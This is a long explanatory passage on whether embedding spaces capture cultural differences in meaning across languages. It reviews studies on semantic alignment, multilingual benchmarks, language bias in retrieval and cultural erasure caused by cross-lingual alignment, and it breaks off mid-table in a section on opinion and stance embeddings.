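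The European Americans clearly preferred categories, and none of the Chinese groups did, in either language. The language of the test also affected some of the Chinese groups' scores. Students from mainland China studying in Michigan averaged 4.6 in Chinese and slightly below zero in English, while students in Beijing averaged 3.2 in Chinese and 1.6 in English. Students from Hong Kong and Singapore, where children learn English early and use it daily, averaged about 1.3 in Chinese and close to zero in English, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment, students in Beijing and Hong Kong took the test in both languages about two weeks apart, and the language again made a difference only in Beijing.

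Ji and colleagues doubt that Chinese or English grammar is the cause, since the same two languages affected one group but not the other. They suggest that people who learn a second language later, in a separate setting, keep separate associations for it. Among other gaps, the study included no Americans who were bilingual in Chinese, and later results are mixed. A psychology textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges describes one study that found no overall difference between Western and East Asian participants, and another in which time pressure affected the choices.

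If the difference is real, "monkey" should be closer to "panda" for some people and closer to "banana" for others. Giving each language its own embedding space would not capture this difference, because the students in Beijing and the Americans in Michigan grouped the same English words differently.

Similarity ratings can cover far more words than triads can. *Multi-SimLex* (2020) contains such ratings in 12 languages, including Mandarin, Spanish, Russian, Welsh and Kiswahili. Each language has the same 1,888 concept pairs, so researchers can compare the ratings directly. It also has 66 cross-language tests, one for each pair of languages.

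However, this design limits what the ratings can show. The pairs had to exist in all 12 languages, so they can't include a distinction that only one language makes. Raters also judged similarity rather than association, so "monkey" and "banana" should score low even if a rater connects them strongly. A model that scores well on this kind of test has learned to put shared categories ahead of associations, as the American students did.

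### The neighbours of a thousand words

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages from 10 families. They used word vectors that other researchers had trained separately on each language's Wikipedia. Coordinates from separately trained spaces can't be compared directly, so they compared the distances between words in one language with the distances between their translations in another.

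The method takes an English word, finds its 100 nearest neighbours on the list, and looks up their French translations. It then checks whether the English word's similarities to its neighbours correlate with the French word's similarities to the translations. Here are three of the neighbours for "beautiful" and "beau":

| English neighbour of "beautiful" | Cosine | French translation | Cosine with "beau" |
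|---|---|---|---|
| colourful | 0.55 | multicolore | 0.22 |
| love | 0.53 | aimer | 0.32 |
| delicate | 0.51 | fin | 0.20 |

The correlation between the two columns of cosines is only 0.16. The lower French numbers don't matter in themselves, since a correlation ignores the overall level. What matters is that "colourful" ranks first in English, while "aimer" ranks first in French. The team repeated the calculation starting from the French word's 100 neighbours, and averaged the two correlations:

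a = ½ (r₁ + r₂)

Here r₁ is the correlation over the English word's neighbours, r₂ is the correlation over the French word's neighbours, and a is the alignment. The alignment, averaged over language pairs, varied widely from one meaning to another.

| Meaning | Average alignment |
|---|---|
| Numbers, units of time, close relatives | mostly 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Wind | 0.38 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
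| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather, branch | 0.12 |

The team found no significant relation between how well a word aligns across languages and how concrete it is, meaning how far it refers to things people can see and touch. The best-aligned words belong to tightly organised sets, such as numbers and kinship terms. Anyone who counts in tens relates five to ten in the same way, and a few distinctions, such as sex and generation, organise most words for close relatives. But Danish builds some of its numbers on twenties, so that its word for seventy comes from "three and a half twenties", and these words align slightly worse with other languages than the regular Danish numbers do.

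The alignment of 0.37 for "dog" should be judged against how well English aligns with itself, not against 1. Thompson and colleagues also compared English with English, using spaces trained on two different collections of text, and found an average alignment of 0.53, with a range from 0.98 for "thirty" to 0 for "rustle". So much of the apparent difference between languages would also appear between two collections in one language. The measure also agrees only moderately with people's judgments. Its correlation with ratings of how similar translations are was 0.33 for 201 Dutch and English translations and 0.29 for Japanese and English.

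The better evidence for culture's influence is that words aligned better between languages of more similar societies, even after the team allowed for geographic distance and the languages' common ancestry. The team compared societies on 92 traits from an ethnographic database, such as how people get their food and how they marry. Culture, history and geography together accounted for about 36% of the variation in alignment. The link with culture was strongest for words about food and drink, time, animals and the body, and weak for words about motion, basic actions, emotion and thought.

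Random training errors would not correlate with marriage customs, but the topics people write about might, since neighbouring societies share animals, dishes and wars, and their encyclopedias probably cover them in similar ways. The team got similar results with film subtitles and general web text, which makes it less likely that Wikipedia alone is responsible. The word list comes from dictionaries of languages in Northern Eurasia, so it provides little evidence about Africa or the Americas.

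An earlier study led by Youn concluded that culture and environment hardly matter. It compared which meanings share a word, as "seven" and "week" do in Hungarian. Thompson and colleagues also found no significant link with culture when they measured shared words. They argue that this measure misses how often people use each sense, and that it accounted for much less of the variation in the Dutch and English ratings.

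### Similar clusters in different places

Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, examined distances between words across the whole vocabulary, not just between neighbours. They trained word vectors on Wikipedia in 35 languages, and also on 38,500 English essays that native speakers of those languages wrote for TOEFL, a test of English for foreign learners.

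The essay writers all answered the same 28 questions in English, so their essays could be compared without translation. Essays by people with the same native language were still closer to each other than to essays by native speakers of other languages, by an average of 0.018 in cosine distance. The gap was a little larger for essays with low marks (0.020) than for those with high marks (0.016). Lewis and colleagues call this pattern a "semantic accent", in which associations from the native language carry over into English. They checked that grammar mistakes didn't account for it. Some of it could still come from subject matter, because students who draw on their own lives will mention different food, cities and holidays.

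To compare the vocabularies, the team sorted the words into groups by meaning, such as food, religion or parts of the body. For each pair of languages, it calculated how well the distances between words agreed, first for words in the same group, such as "bread" and "soup", and then for words in different groups, such as "bread" and "prayer". Agreement was higher within groups, by 0.058 on average in the essays and 0.038 in Wikipedia. Languages form similar clusters but differ more in which clusters lie near each other. For example, words about music might lie close to religion in one language and closer to war in another.

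The gap is consistent but not large, and part of it may come from noise in training. Words from different groups tend to lie far apart at fairly similar distances, so a little noise can change how those distances rank. The 1,100 essays for each language are a very small collection for training word vectors, so the vectors must be noisy. However, the gap appeared in both kinds of text, and also when the team grouped the words according to other languages instead of English.

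Distances within a group determine whether a search for "soup" finds "broth". Sociologists use directions to measure associations that depend on distances between groups, such as whether a text about family lies near texts about honour, health or law. If Lewis and colleagues are right, a shared space is safer for ordinary search than for that kind of research.

Lewis and colleagues also found that concrete words differ less between languages than abstract ones. Across ten bands of words grouped by concreteness, average agreement between languages had a correlation of about 0.8 with concreteness in both kinds of text. Thompson and colleagues had found no such relation, but differences in method explain much of the disagreement. They used about a thousand words from 21 subject areas and compared only each word's nearest neighbours, while Lewis and colleagues sampled 10,000 words from the whole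 vocabulary and used the distances between all of them. When Lewis and colleagues repeated the older analysis, they found a small effect, which grew as they added words and distances.

The Wikipedia analysis used Google Translate to translate the words, and it probably makes worse choices for "justice" than for "spoon". This could produce the same pattern even if the meanings didn't differ. The essays needed no translation and still showed the effect, so translation errors probably don't explain all of it. A correlation over ten averages also looks stronger than the relation for single words, and the team acknowledges that concreteness predicts only part of the variation.

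### Lists that native speakers write

The choice of word lists also affects comparisons between languages, including WEAT's test of whether flower names are closer to pleasant words than insect names are. The usual lists came from American students. Students in Maryland and Illinois named flowers and insects, and students in Ohio rated words for pleasantness. Researchers have often translated these lists to test other languages. *A systematic review of bias detection methods for non-English word embeddings* (Puttick, Ikae and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 studies and concluded that translation is often not enough.

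España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño (2022) point out in *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality* that the Spanish list translates "blade" as "hoja", which also means a sheet of paper, and uses "violín" for both "fiddle" and "violin". They therefore asked volunteers to write lists from scratch, with 25 common words for each of six categories (flowers, insects, instruments, weapons, pleasant things and unpleasant things). They called the collection CA-WEAT, for "cultural aware" tests, and used 82 of the lists, in nine languages, to test 16 embedding models.

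Psychologists regard the preference for flowers over insects as close to universal, so it should be an easy case. Models trained on a single language did show the association, but its average size varied between languages, and its size also varied a great deal within them. Five American volunteers wrote English word lists, and in one model, three of the five lists gave results compatible with no association. A researcher with only one list could easily mistake an effect of word choice for a property of the language.

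The nine languages differed less when España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño used the median result from several native word lists than when they used one translated list. Some of the differences earlier researchers had found between languages therefore probably came from the lists. The evidence is uneven, with 24 lists each for Italian and German and only one for Arabic. In models trained on many languages together, the association of flowers with pleasantness was often weaker, and in some cases insects came out as more pleasant than flowers. The researchers tested single words without context, although models such as BERT work on whole sentences.

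### Feelings in Polish, English and French

Another way to reduce the influence of a short list is to build a direction from thousands of human ratings. Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, used published ratings of about 4,900 Polish, 13,900 English and 1,000 French words for valence (how pleasant a word is) and arousal (how exciting or calming it is). The Polish and English ratings also covered dominance (how far a word suggests being in control). These scales roughly match the three dimensions Osgood found.

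The team used word vectors that other researchers had rotated into one shared space using translated words. For each language and scale, it found the direction in that space that best predicts the ratings. It could then calculate the cosine between, for example, the Polish and English directions for arousal. The table shows the range in which each cosine probably lies.

| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
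|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87–0.89 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.64–0.72 |
| English and French | 0.69–0.80 | 0.64–0.73 | no French ratings |
| Polish and French | 0.64–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 | no French ratings |

All of these cosines show strong agreement, but even a high cosine leaves room for a particular group of words to get opposite scores in the two languages. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.88, the vector from one to the other has length √(2 − 2 × 0.88), or 0.49. A word that points exactly along that vector would score 0.24 in one language and −0.24 in the other, even though most words would get similar scores in both.

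Sikora and colleagues looked for these groups by finding the words closest to the difference between two directions. For arousal, the words on the Polish side were about killing, illness and arrest, while those on the English side were about art, decoration and sightseeing. The clusters on the French side included words about relatives and longing. For dominance, the Polish words were about rulers, warlords and demons, and the English words were about kitchens, meals and office tasks. The differences for valence were weaker and harder to interpret.

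Reading national character into these lists is risky, as other groups of words show. Some consisted of Polish towns such as Tarnów, American places such as Allegheny, or surnames from Quebec. One English group for valence contained "unblocked", "indeffed" and a username, which seem to come from Wikipedia editors discussing banned users. Larger groups on the same side, about accusations, evidence and blocking, may come partly from the same discussions.

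The lower agreement with French may also arise because a direction based on 1,000 words is less precise than one based on 13,900, and imprecision lowers the cosine. Aligning the spaces raises it, because the developers had already moved translations towards each other. Sikora and colleagues present the word groups as hypotheses to test with matched words and bilingual raters, which seems right.

### The case for one structure

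Some researchers are more impressed by the agreement. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different data, including text and images, are converging on the same statistical model of reality. Fewer solutions work for large models that must do many tasks, so these models should end up with similar ones. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which correspond here to texts and images.

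Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, set out the mathematics behind the proposal. It starts from how much more often two events occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two events a and b is log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))], where P(a, b) is the probability that both occur, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. Contrastive training, like the training of word2vec, pushes the dot product of two vectors towards their PMI. If every language and every camera recorded the same events without loss, PMI would be the same in all of them. With enough data, separately trained models would then have the same distances between vectors, and their spaces would differ only by a rotation.

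The argument allows for more cultural difference than its name suggests. Suppose that "wedding" and "gold" each occur in 1% of the sentences in two languages. In the first language, they occur together in 10 sentences in 10,000, ten times the chance rate, so the PMI is log 10, or 2.3. In the second, they occur together in 2 sentences in 10,000, twice the chance rate, so the PMI is log 2, or 0.7. If gold is part of weddings in only one of the two societies, both numbers are accurate, and the two embedding spaces should differ. The proof requires all the data to record the same events, but people in different places live through different events and differ in which ones they find worth mentioning.

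The practical evidence for convergence is strong all the same. In one line of work, researchers take word vectors from two languages and look for the rotation W that brings them closest together:

minimise ‖WX − Y‖²

The columns of X are the vectors of words in one language, and the columns of Y are the vectors of their translations. A rotation preserves all distances within a language, so it works well only if the two spaces already have a similar shape. Guillaume Lample and colleagues found a rotation without using a dictionary. They adjusted it until a second program could no longer identify which language a vector came from, then refined it using the best matches. Between English and Spanish or Italian, the translations were as good as those from methods that started with a dictionary. Mikel Artetxe and colleagues later got a similar approach to work for English and Finnish, which are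 much less alike.

In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues did something similar for whole texts with a method called vec2vec. It converts embeddings from one model's space to another's by learning to map both models' embeddings into a common space and back out. It needs no access to the first model and no text for which both embeddings are known. The converted embeddings had cosine similarities of up to 0.92 with the second model's own embeddings of the same texts. They kept enough information for the team to infer facts about the texts and partly reconstruct them.

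Ramidi and Scharp use results like these, along with comparisons between text, images, sounds and brain recordings, to argue for the weaker claim that separately trained spaces share a structure, but not that it is the structure of reality. Models place "dragon" near words for snakes and monsters in both English and Portuguese, although dragons don't exist. Many philosophers also doubt that "good" and "ought" describe anything in the world. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that the shared structure comes from human experience, since people tend to mention together things they encounter together. On this view, two languages should agree more when their speakers share more experience, which fits what Thompson and colleagues found.

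Researchers use "alignment" for very different degrees of agreement. One group matched images to the correct label out of ten 51% of the time without any paired examples, against 10% by chance. Another compared word vectors with brain signals from people listening to stories and found correlations of 0.06 and 0.09. Both results suggest some shared structure, but the brain correlations are close to zero.

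### Agreement on average and difference in detail

The two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A word translation counts as correct if the right French word is the nearest after the rotation. "Beau" can be the nearest word to "beautiful" even if the two words relate quite differently to "colourful" and "love". So translation can succeed for most words even when Thompson and colleagues' measure, which depends on the order of the neighbours, is low.

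Averages also hide differences that are concentrated in one area. Two languages could agree exactly on how good 950 out of 1,000 things are, while for the other 50, whatever is good in one language is equally bad in the other. If both sets are spread evenly around the middle of the scale, the correlation over all 1,000 is still 0.90. If all 50 concern religion or marriage, that high correlation doesn't show that the space is reliable for studying those topics.

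Neither side has fully dealt with the influence of the training text. Models trained on the same web pages will resemble each other whether or not meaning has a universal structure, and so will embedding spaces for two languages whose training texts are translations of each other. Ramidi and Scharp add that common training methods may impose similar shapes on quite different data. They propose comparing models trained on text from entirely different cultures, or on simulated worlds whose structure researchers know.

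Agreement between languages is weakest as evidence of shared meaning when one model processes them all. Libovický (2023), in *Is a Prestigious Job the same as a Prestigious Country?*, tested four multilingual sentence models in 13 European languages. He put the names of 40 European countries into sentences such as "They come from Bulgaria" and looked for the direction along which the embeddings differed most. In nearly every language and model, this direction separated Eastern from Western Europe. The average correlation between a country's position along it and national income per person ranged from 0.47 to 0.79 across models.

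The result shows that wealth and the old Cold War border are prominent in these models, whatever the language of the sentence. This isn't evidence that Bulgarian and French speakers think of Europe in the same way, because Libovický translated the sentences from English by machine and all four models had learned to place different languages in a shared space. He also built a direction from prestigious and less prestigious jobs, which was only weakly related to the countries in three of the models. In the fourth, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, richer countries tended to lie towards one end of that direction. A program that used this model to compare job applicants could treat them differently because of where they come from.

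The training text can also make languages look more different than they are, as the Polish towns and the comparison of English with English show. Lewis and colleagues' study of essays comes closest to a fair test, because everyone wrote in the same language and answered the same questions. It also found the smallest differences that could be called cultural, a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences this small don't prevent a shared embedding space from matching most translations.

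"Beautiful" and "colourful" have a cosine of 0.55 in the English space, while "beau" and "multicolore" have a cosine of 0.22 in the French one. If a model with a shared space puts each word at exactly the same point as its translation, both pairs must have the same cosine, so at least one language's distances have to change.

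## What happens when many languages share one space

In a shared space, the training method largely determines which language's distances change. Some methods move both languages, while others keep English fixed and move the rest.

Developers accept these changes because multilingual models tend to sort text by language unless training corrects it. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) tested embeddings from language models that had not been trained to produce them, using 1,500 groups of parallel sentences in 18 languages. In 36.2% of comparisons, a sentence was closer to an unrelated sentence in the same language than to its own translation. A search using such embeddings would often rank text on the wrong subject in the user's language above a page in another language that has the answer.

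### How alignment works

Cross-lingual alignment trains a model to give translations the same or nearby positions. Developers collect sentences with their translations, embed both, and adjust the model so that the two embeddings move closer together.

One way to do this is contrastive training with translations as the matching pairs. LaBSE, a Google model for 109 languages, was trained this way. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) gives a version of the usual contrastive loss without a temperature. If a sentence has a cosine of 0.9 with its translation and 0 with the only other candidate, the loss is 0.34, and it falls to 0.31 if the first cosine reaches 1. Training therefore keeps pulling the sentence and its translation together even when the translation already scores far higher than the other candidate. With a low temperature this pull almost disappears,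 so some contrastive models leave small gaps between translations.

The other common method trains a "student" model to copy an English "teacher". The small open model multilingual-MiniLM learned in this way. For an English sentence x and its translation y, the loss is

‖S(x) − T(x)‖² + ‖S(y) − T(x)‖²

where T is the teacher's embedding and S is the student's. The loss reaches zero only when the student puts both sentences exactly where the teacher put the English one. The teacher never processes the other language, so a perfect student would copy its English distances to "beau" and "multicolore", however French writers use those words.

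Neither loss has a term for differences that ought to remain. The embeddings of two translations may be far apart because the model is poor at one of the languages, because the translator made a mistake, or because the two groups of speakers associate different things with the sentence. Both losses treat the distance as error in all three cases, and training reduces it.

Alignment can also merge words within one language. Indonesian speakers usually call an older sibling *kakak* and a younger one *adik*, while English speakers say "my brother" whether he is older or younger. Translators will so match "my brother is ill" with a sentence about a *kakak* in one text and an *adik* in another. If training gives each Indonesian sentence a cosine of 0.95 with the English one, then by the triangle inequality for angles, the two Indonesian sentences must have a cosine of at least 0.80 with each other,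 although Indonesian speakers would rarely confuse them.

### Three faults that look alike

Suppose somebody in Vientiane searches in Lao for advice on wedding gifts. The model may handle Lao so badly that it returns pages about something else. That is a quality problem, and more training on Lao should help. Or the model may handle Lao well but rank an English page above an equally good Lao one, which is a language preference.

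The model may also treat Lao and English pages evenly but lose a cultural distinction, placing a gift customary in Laos and one customary in Ohio at the same point. A benchmark that rewards matching translations won't detect this loss, and training to raise the score may make it worse. Researchers often call all three faults bias, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the others, and they need different remedies.

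### Quality in ten Southeast Asian languages

In *SEA-BED*, Ponwitayarat, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2026) tested 17 embedding models on 169 datasets in ten Southeast Asian languages, from Indonesian, with about 200 million speakers, to Tetum, with 1.3 million. The nine task types include search, classification, grouping, rated similarity and finding translations. Native speakers wrote 120 of the datasets. MMTEB, the general multilingual benchmark, has only 22 datasets for the region.

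The table shows some of the average scores, out of 100.

| Model | Indonesian | Thai | Burmese | Lao | All ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5 Large Instruct | 79.5 | 81.1 | 78.4 | 83.9 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | 79.7 | 81.5 | 74.9 | 78.2 | 77.3 |
| LaBSE | 74.0 | 70.2 | 73.6 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B | 75.6 | 75.9 | 49.1 | 29.8 | 60.7 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 78.3 | 55.2 | 32.8 | 24.0 | 52.9 |

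Scores for different languages aren't comparable, because Indonesian has 70 datasets and Lao has 19, with different tasks. Models can be compared within a language, though, and the gaps are sometimes huge. OpenAI's small model is about one point behind the model with the best average in Indonesian and 60 points behind it in Lao. No model came first in every language or every task. Two chatbots trained specifically for Southeast Asian languages had the lowest averages, 39 and 34, so training on a language isn't enough without training for embeddings.

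Developers often build tests for smaller languages by translating English ones. To see whether this matters, Ponwitayarat and colleagues compared Google's translations of English similarity tests with versions by native speakers of Thai and Burmese. In Thai, the scores differed by less than 2 points for 16 of the 17 models. Google's Burmese translations sometimes contained Thai words, and the Burmese scores differed by up to 4.1 points, with some models scoring higher on the machine translations and others on the human ones. One model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence beat Qwen3 Embedding 8B by 1.5 points on the machine translations and lost to it by 2.9 on the human ones.

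Even the human translations start from English sentences, and the similarity ratings presumably come from the original English raters. The translators were also told to keep sentence subjects gender-neutral, because Thai and Burmese have forms that reveal the speaker's gender. This makes the versions easier to compare, but the test then leaves out a distinction that these languages make and English doesn't.

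Ponwitayarat and colleagues conclude that the usual assumption of a "perspective-independent semantic space", where meaning alone determines distance, does not hold in practice. Their scores show that one model's distances are far more reliable in some languages than in others, but most of this difference is uneven model quality. A model that scores 24 in Lao probably learned from very little Lao text, and we can't infer from its failure whether Lao speakers see things differently.

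### Which languages a search favours

Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, tested whether embeddings favor some languages over others. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document, trying every order, and measured the cosine similarity between the whole document's embedding and the embedding of each article on its own. A fair embedding would be equally close to every article.

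Here are the average cosines for documents of three articles in the same language, using Alibaba's model mGTE.

| Language | First article | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Chinese | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| German | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Korean | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Hindi | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

In German, Korean and Hindi, the document's embedding was nearly identical to the first article's, so a search for the second article would probably miss the document. In documents that mixed languages, English articles remained strongly represented in the embedding regardless of their position. When two English articles followed a German one, the document's embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the German article and 0.69 and 0.66 with the English ones.

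Schuhmacher and colleagues describe this as a disadvantage for languages with less training data, but German, which they count as well-resourced, did no better than Hindi. Both models they tested favored English, and mGTE also favored Chinese.

Schuhmacher and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention, the weights that determine how much each part of a text contributes to the embedding. In mGTE, the opening got the most weight. Without retraining the model, they rescaled the weights so that each fixed-length stretch of text got the same total. Later articles then counted about as much as earlier ones, but later articles in English outweighed a first article in another language. The advantage of coming first had masked part of the preference for English. They measured cosines rather than search results, and only in two models of one general type, so the practical effect is still uncertain.

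Image search shows a similar preference. In *Evaluating Perspectival Biases in Cross-Modal Retrieval*, Saengsukhiran, Chomphooyod and colleagues (2026) used images as queries and captions in 36 languages as the texts to find. Every image has suitable captions in every language, so a fair search should favour no language. They measured how far the mix of languages in the top ten results was from even. The score was 15.4 for CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned mainly from English captions, and between 12.7 and 12.8 for two models with explicit cross-lingual alignment. Newer models built on multimodal chatbots fell in between. Ten results can't cover 36 languages, so the score can't reach zero and is useful only for comparing models.

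### When alignment helps and when it erases

Saengsukhiran and colleagues also asked whether the language of a query pulls the results towards a particular culture. They collected 11,724 images of 138 everyday concepts from 16 countries. Given the Thai word for "train", a model had to choose between a foreign train, a Thai dance and something unrelated, such as the Eiffel Tower. The bias score is

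SP = (share of choices that match only the culture) / (share that match the concept)

Across all the languages, CLIP chose the right concept 51% of the time and the culturally associated image 41% of the time, so its score was 0.80. An aligned model chose the right concept 86% of the time and the culturally associated image 7% of the time, for a score of 0.08.

CLIP's apparent cultural preference is largely a result of poor quality. The model handles non-Latin scripts badly, so the script itself may be the only information it can use, and it associates that script with Thailand. Languages whose words lay further from those of other languages in a model's space tended to have higher bias scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The aligned model's clearest failure was Yoruba, which was missing from its alignment training.

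The team then used queries such as "train of Japan", written in Thai. The aligned model found a Japanese train 78% of the time. Jina Embeddings v4, a newer model without explicit alignment, did so 58% of the time. It chose an image from the query language's own culture, such as a Thai train, 20% of the time.

Alignment appears to correct bias on these tests, but Han and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in October 2025. They studied language models that generate text, not embedding models, and asked whether alignment causes "cultural erasure", in which a model stops giving different answers where the right answer depends on the place. For example, a Greek speaker and an American who ask for the emergency number need different numbers.

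*Transfer* and *localization* each measure accuracy after alignment minus accuracy before it. Transfer covers academic and professional questions whose answers should be the same everywhere, and localization covers questions about everyday local life. Phrases such as "in Greece" were removed from the local questions so that the model had to infer the country from the language. The tests used Google's Gemma 3 12B in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic, with four alignment methods.

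| Method | Average transfer |
|---|---|
| Pulling translations together in a middle layer | +2.3 points |
| Training the model to prefer answers in the question's language | +1.9 points |
| Training on translated instructions and answers | +0.9 points |
| Adding an "English" vector to the activations | +0.3 points |

All four methods made the local answers worse. Training on answers in the question's language caused the largest loss, 3.4 points, and translated instructions caused the smallest. About 40% of the local questions included an answer option associated with the United States or Britain. The models chose that option more often as training went on when the question was in another language.

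The measure of local knowledge is rough. It counts only Spain's answers as correct for Spanish, although most Spanish speakers live in the Americas. Three of the methods involved training on conversations translated from English, so English content could explain part of the loss. That content can't explain all of the loss, because adding an "English" vector involves no training and still lowered the local score.

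To see whether the local knowledge was gone, Han and colleagues tried steering, which changes a model's activations while it processes a question. They averaged the difference in activations at one layer between questions with and without the country's name, then added this "local" vector to the model's activations. In the model trained on translated instructions, this raised local accuracy from 46.9% to 48.1% and lowered transfer accuracy by 0.14 points. Adding an "English" vector at layer 20 and the local vector at layer 28 of the model's 48 layers improved both accuracies. It also reduced how often the model chose American and British answers by up to 4 points. But the most strongly aligned models responded least, and steering never brought that rate back to the original model's level. So some of the local knowledge was still there but suppressed, while some seems to have been unrecoverable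 with this method.

The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they define a good result differently. Saengsukhiran and colleagues count any pull towards the culture of the query's language as a fault, while Han and colleagues count it as correct when the question is local. A Thai speaker who searches for "train" may well want a Thai train, but Saengsukhiran and colleagues left Thai trains out of the simple test, so it can't show whether alignment has made them harder to find.

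It is unclear whether alignment erases as much in embedding models. There is some reason to expect that it does, since the training losses are similar and a search system gets only the final embedding. A search system also can't ask which country the user means, as a chatbot can, so it has to rank documents by their embeddings' distances from the query.

### Measuring culture with aligned models

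Researchers increasingly use multilingual embeddings to measure how far cultures differ. This is circular if training has removed such differences from the embeddings. A small distance may mean that two groups agree, or that the embeddings don't capture their disagreement.

*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) translated English social media posts into Polish and compared the two versions with LaBSE. The average cosine was 0.889, against about 0.30 for random pairs, and the paper takes this as evidence of a faithful translation. But LaBSE was trained to give translations high cosines. The score shows that the Polish posts are recognisable as translations, but a translation that softened an insult might score nearly as high. The paper's manual check found slang whose tone had changed. A stronger test would deliberately alter the moral tone of some translations and check how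 far the cosine falls.

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, faced the same problem with the morals that readers draw from stories. They machine-translated summaries of 14 novels into 14 languages and asked three people per version for the story's lesson, which gave 588 morals. They compared the morals using LaBSE, multilingual-MiniLM and an English model run on GPT-4o's translations.

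Morals by people who wrote in different languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.42. The average was 0.011 higher for people who wrote in the same language, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). The team found no significant effect of reading a translated story instead of the original on how similar two readers' morals were (p = 0.213). This test covered translation of the stories, so it doesn't show that morals keep their meaning when translated.

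Both results are hard to interpret because the measure can understate or overstate cultural differences. Alignment and GPT-4o's translations may each have removed real differences between languages. Imperfect alignment also lowers the cosine similarity between languages even when the meaning is the same, which could produce a gap of 0.011 without any cultural difference. Wu and Piper acknowledge that nobody has checked these scores against human judgements of the morals.

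Their comparison of people with chatbots is more convincing. Morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more alike across languages than those from people. The same embedding models scored both groups, so a general flattening of differences between languages would affect both and is unlikely to explain the gap. In a survey with more than 2,100 choices between two morals, readers also slightly preferred morals from their own country and language. This is evidence of a cultural difference that doesn't depend on any embedding.

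Using only English text avoids the problem of aligning languages, but cultural assumptions can still affect the results. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, had a Gemini model write 600 English metaphors for ideas such as time and death, some for a named country and some for none. They then used a Gemini embedding model to compare the metaphors. Death metaphors written for no particular country lay closer to the American ones than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones, but for success they lay closer to the Japanese ones. These distances mix the idea behind a metaphor with its imagery, so a mention of a stepwell could by itself count as a cultural difference. Distances weren't needed for one of the clearest findings, that 17 of 20 death metaphors for India described a clay pot breaking and the air inside it rejoining the sky.

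### Models built for a region

The most common remedy in 2026 has been to adapt a general model to particular languages. *SEA-LION-Embedding* (Limkonchotiwat, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model for Southeast Asia, trained on 245 million text pairs from the region's languages and 14 million examples with instructions. The model scored 0.800 on SEA-BED, compared with 0.789 for Multilingual E5 Large Instruct, the best earlier model. The gain was 0.035 in Tamil and 0.024 in Filipino, but only 0.002 in Lao, and the score in Burmese fell slightly.

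This result depended on more than regional data. When Limkonchotiwat and colleagues removed the instruction examples in other languages, the score fell from 0.800 to 0.755. They also trained the model to reproduce the similarity scores of Multilingual E5 Large Instruct, and without that step the score was 0.776. So the regional model worked best when it learned partly from a general model's similarity scores.

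Saidzoda, Maxudov and colleagues (2026) in Tajikistan adapted the same E5 model for Tajik in *Saidzoda-Tajik-E5-Large*. Tajik has twelve letters that Russian lacks, counting capitals and small letters separately, and E5 converts four of them into the same "unknown" symbol. Their company trained the model on 235,140 pairs, many containing questions that its own language model had written about Tajik laws, web pages and encyclopedia articles. The share of legal questions with the right passage in the top ten results rose from 80.2% to 93.6%.

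But the same language model wrote the test questions on law. On the one test that people wrote, the share rose only from 92.2% to 95.2%, a gain that Saidzoda and colleagues call likely but unconfirmed. Replacing the missing letters with similar Russian ones made the results slightly worse. Missing letters are only part of the problem, since the smallest Qwen3 embedding model covers the whole Tajik alphabet but found the right legal passage for only 35.9% of the questions.

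*SkMTEB* (2026), a Slovak project, shows that such models can be small. It removed unneeded vocabulary from Multilingual E5 models and trained them further on Slovak. The resulting models were up to 62% smaller and still performed about as well as commercial services.

All three projects improve quality, but they start from the E5 family and so inherit its arrangement of languages. *Steering beyond Language* makes the space even more uniform by removing the directions that identify a text's language. This should help a search reach pages in other languages, but it doesn't restore distinctions that alignment has merged. Developers of a regional model could test whether it restores these distinctions by embedding pairs of sentences that differ only in a local distinction, such as *kakak* and *adik*, and checking whether they lie further apart than in the general model.

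## Opinion, stance and implied meaning

Embeddings can also lose distinctions within a single language. "The council should close the market" and "The council should not close the market" share a topic and nearly all their words, but express opposite opinions. Losing this distinction often does little harm in a search, since someone reading about the market may want both. It matters more when a program uses distances between embeddings to sort people by opinion, for example to form discussion groups or to pick a few comments to represent thousands.

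Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, distinguish the semantic similarity that embedding models usually measure from what they call preferential similarity. Two texts are preferentially similar if a person who agrees with one would also agree with the other.

### Topic, wording and stance

Suppose an embedding had only three coordinates, one each for topic, wording and stance. The table compares one person's statement with two others.

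| Statement | Topic | Wording | Stance | Cosine with the person's statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
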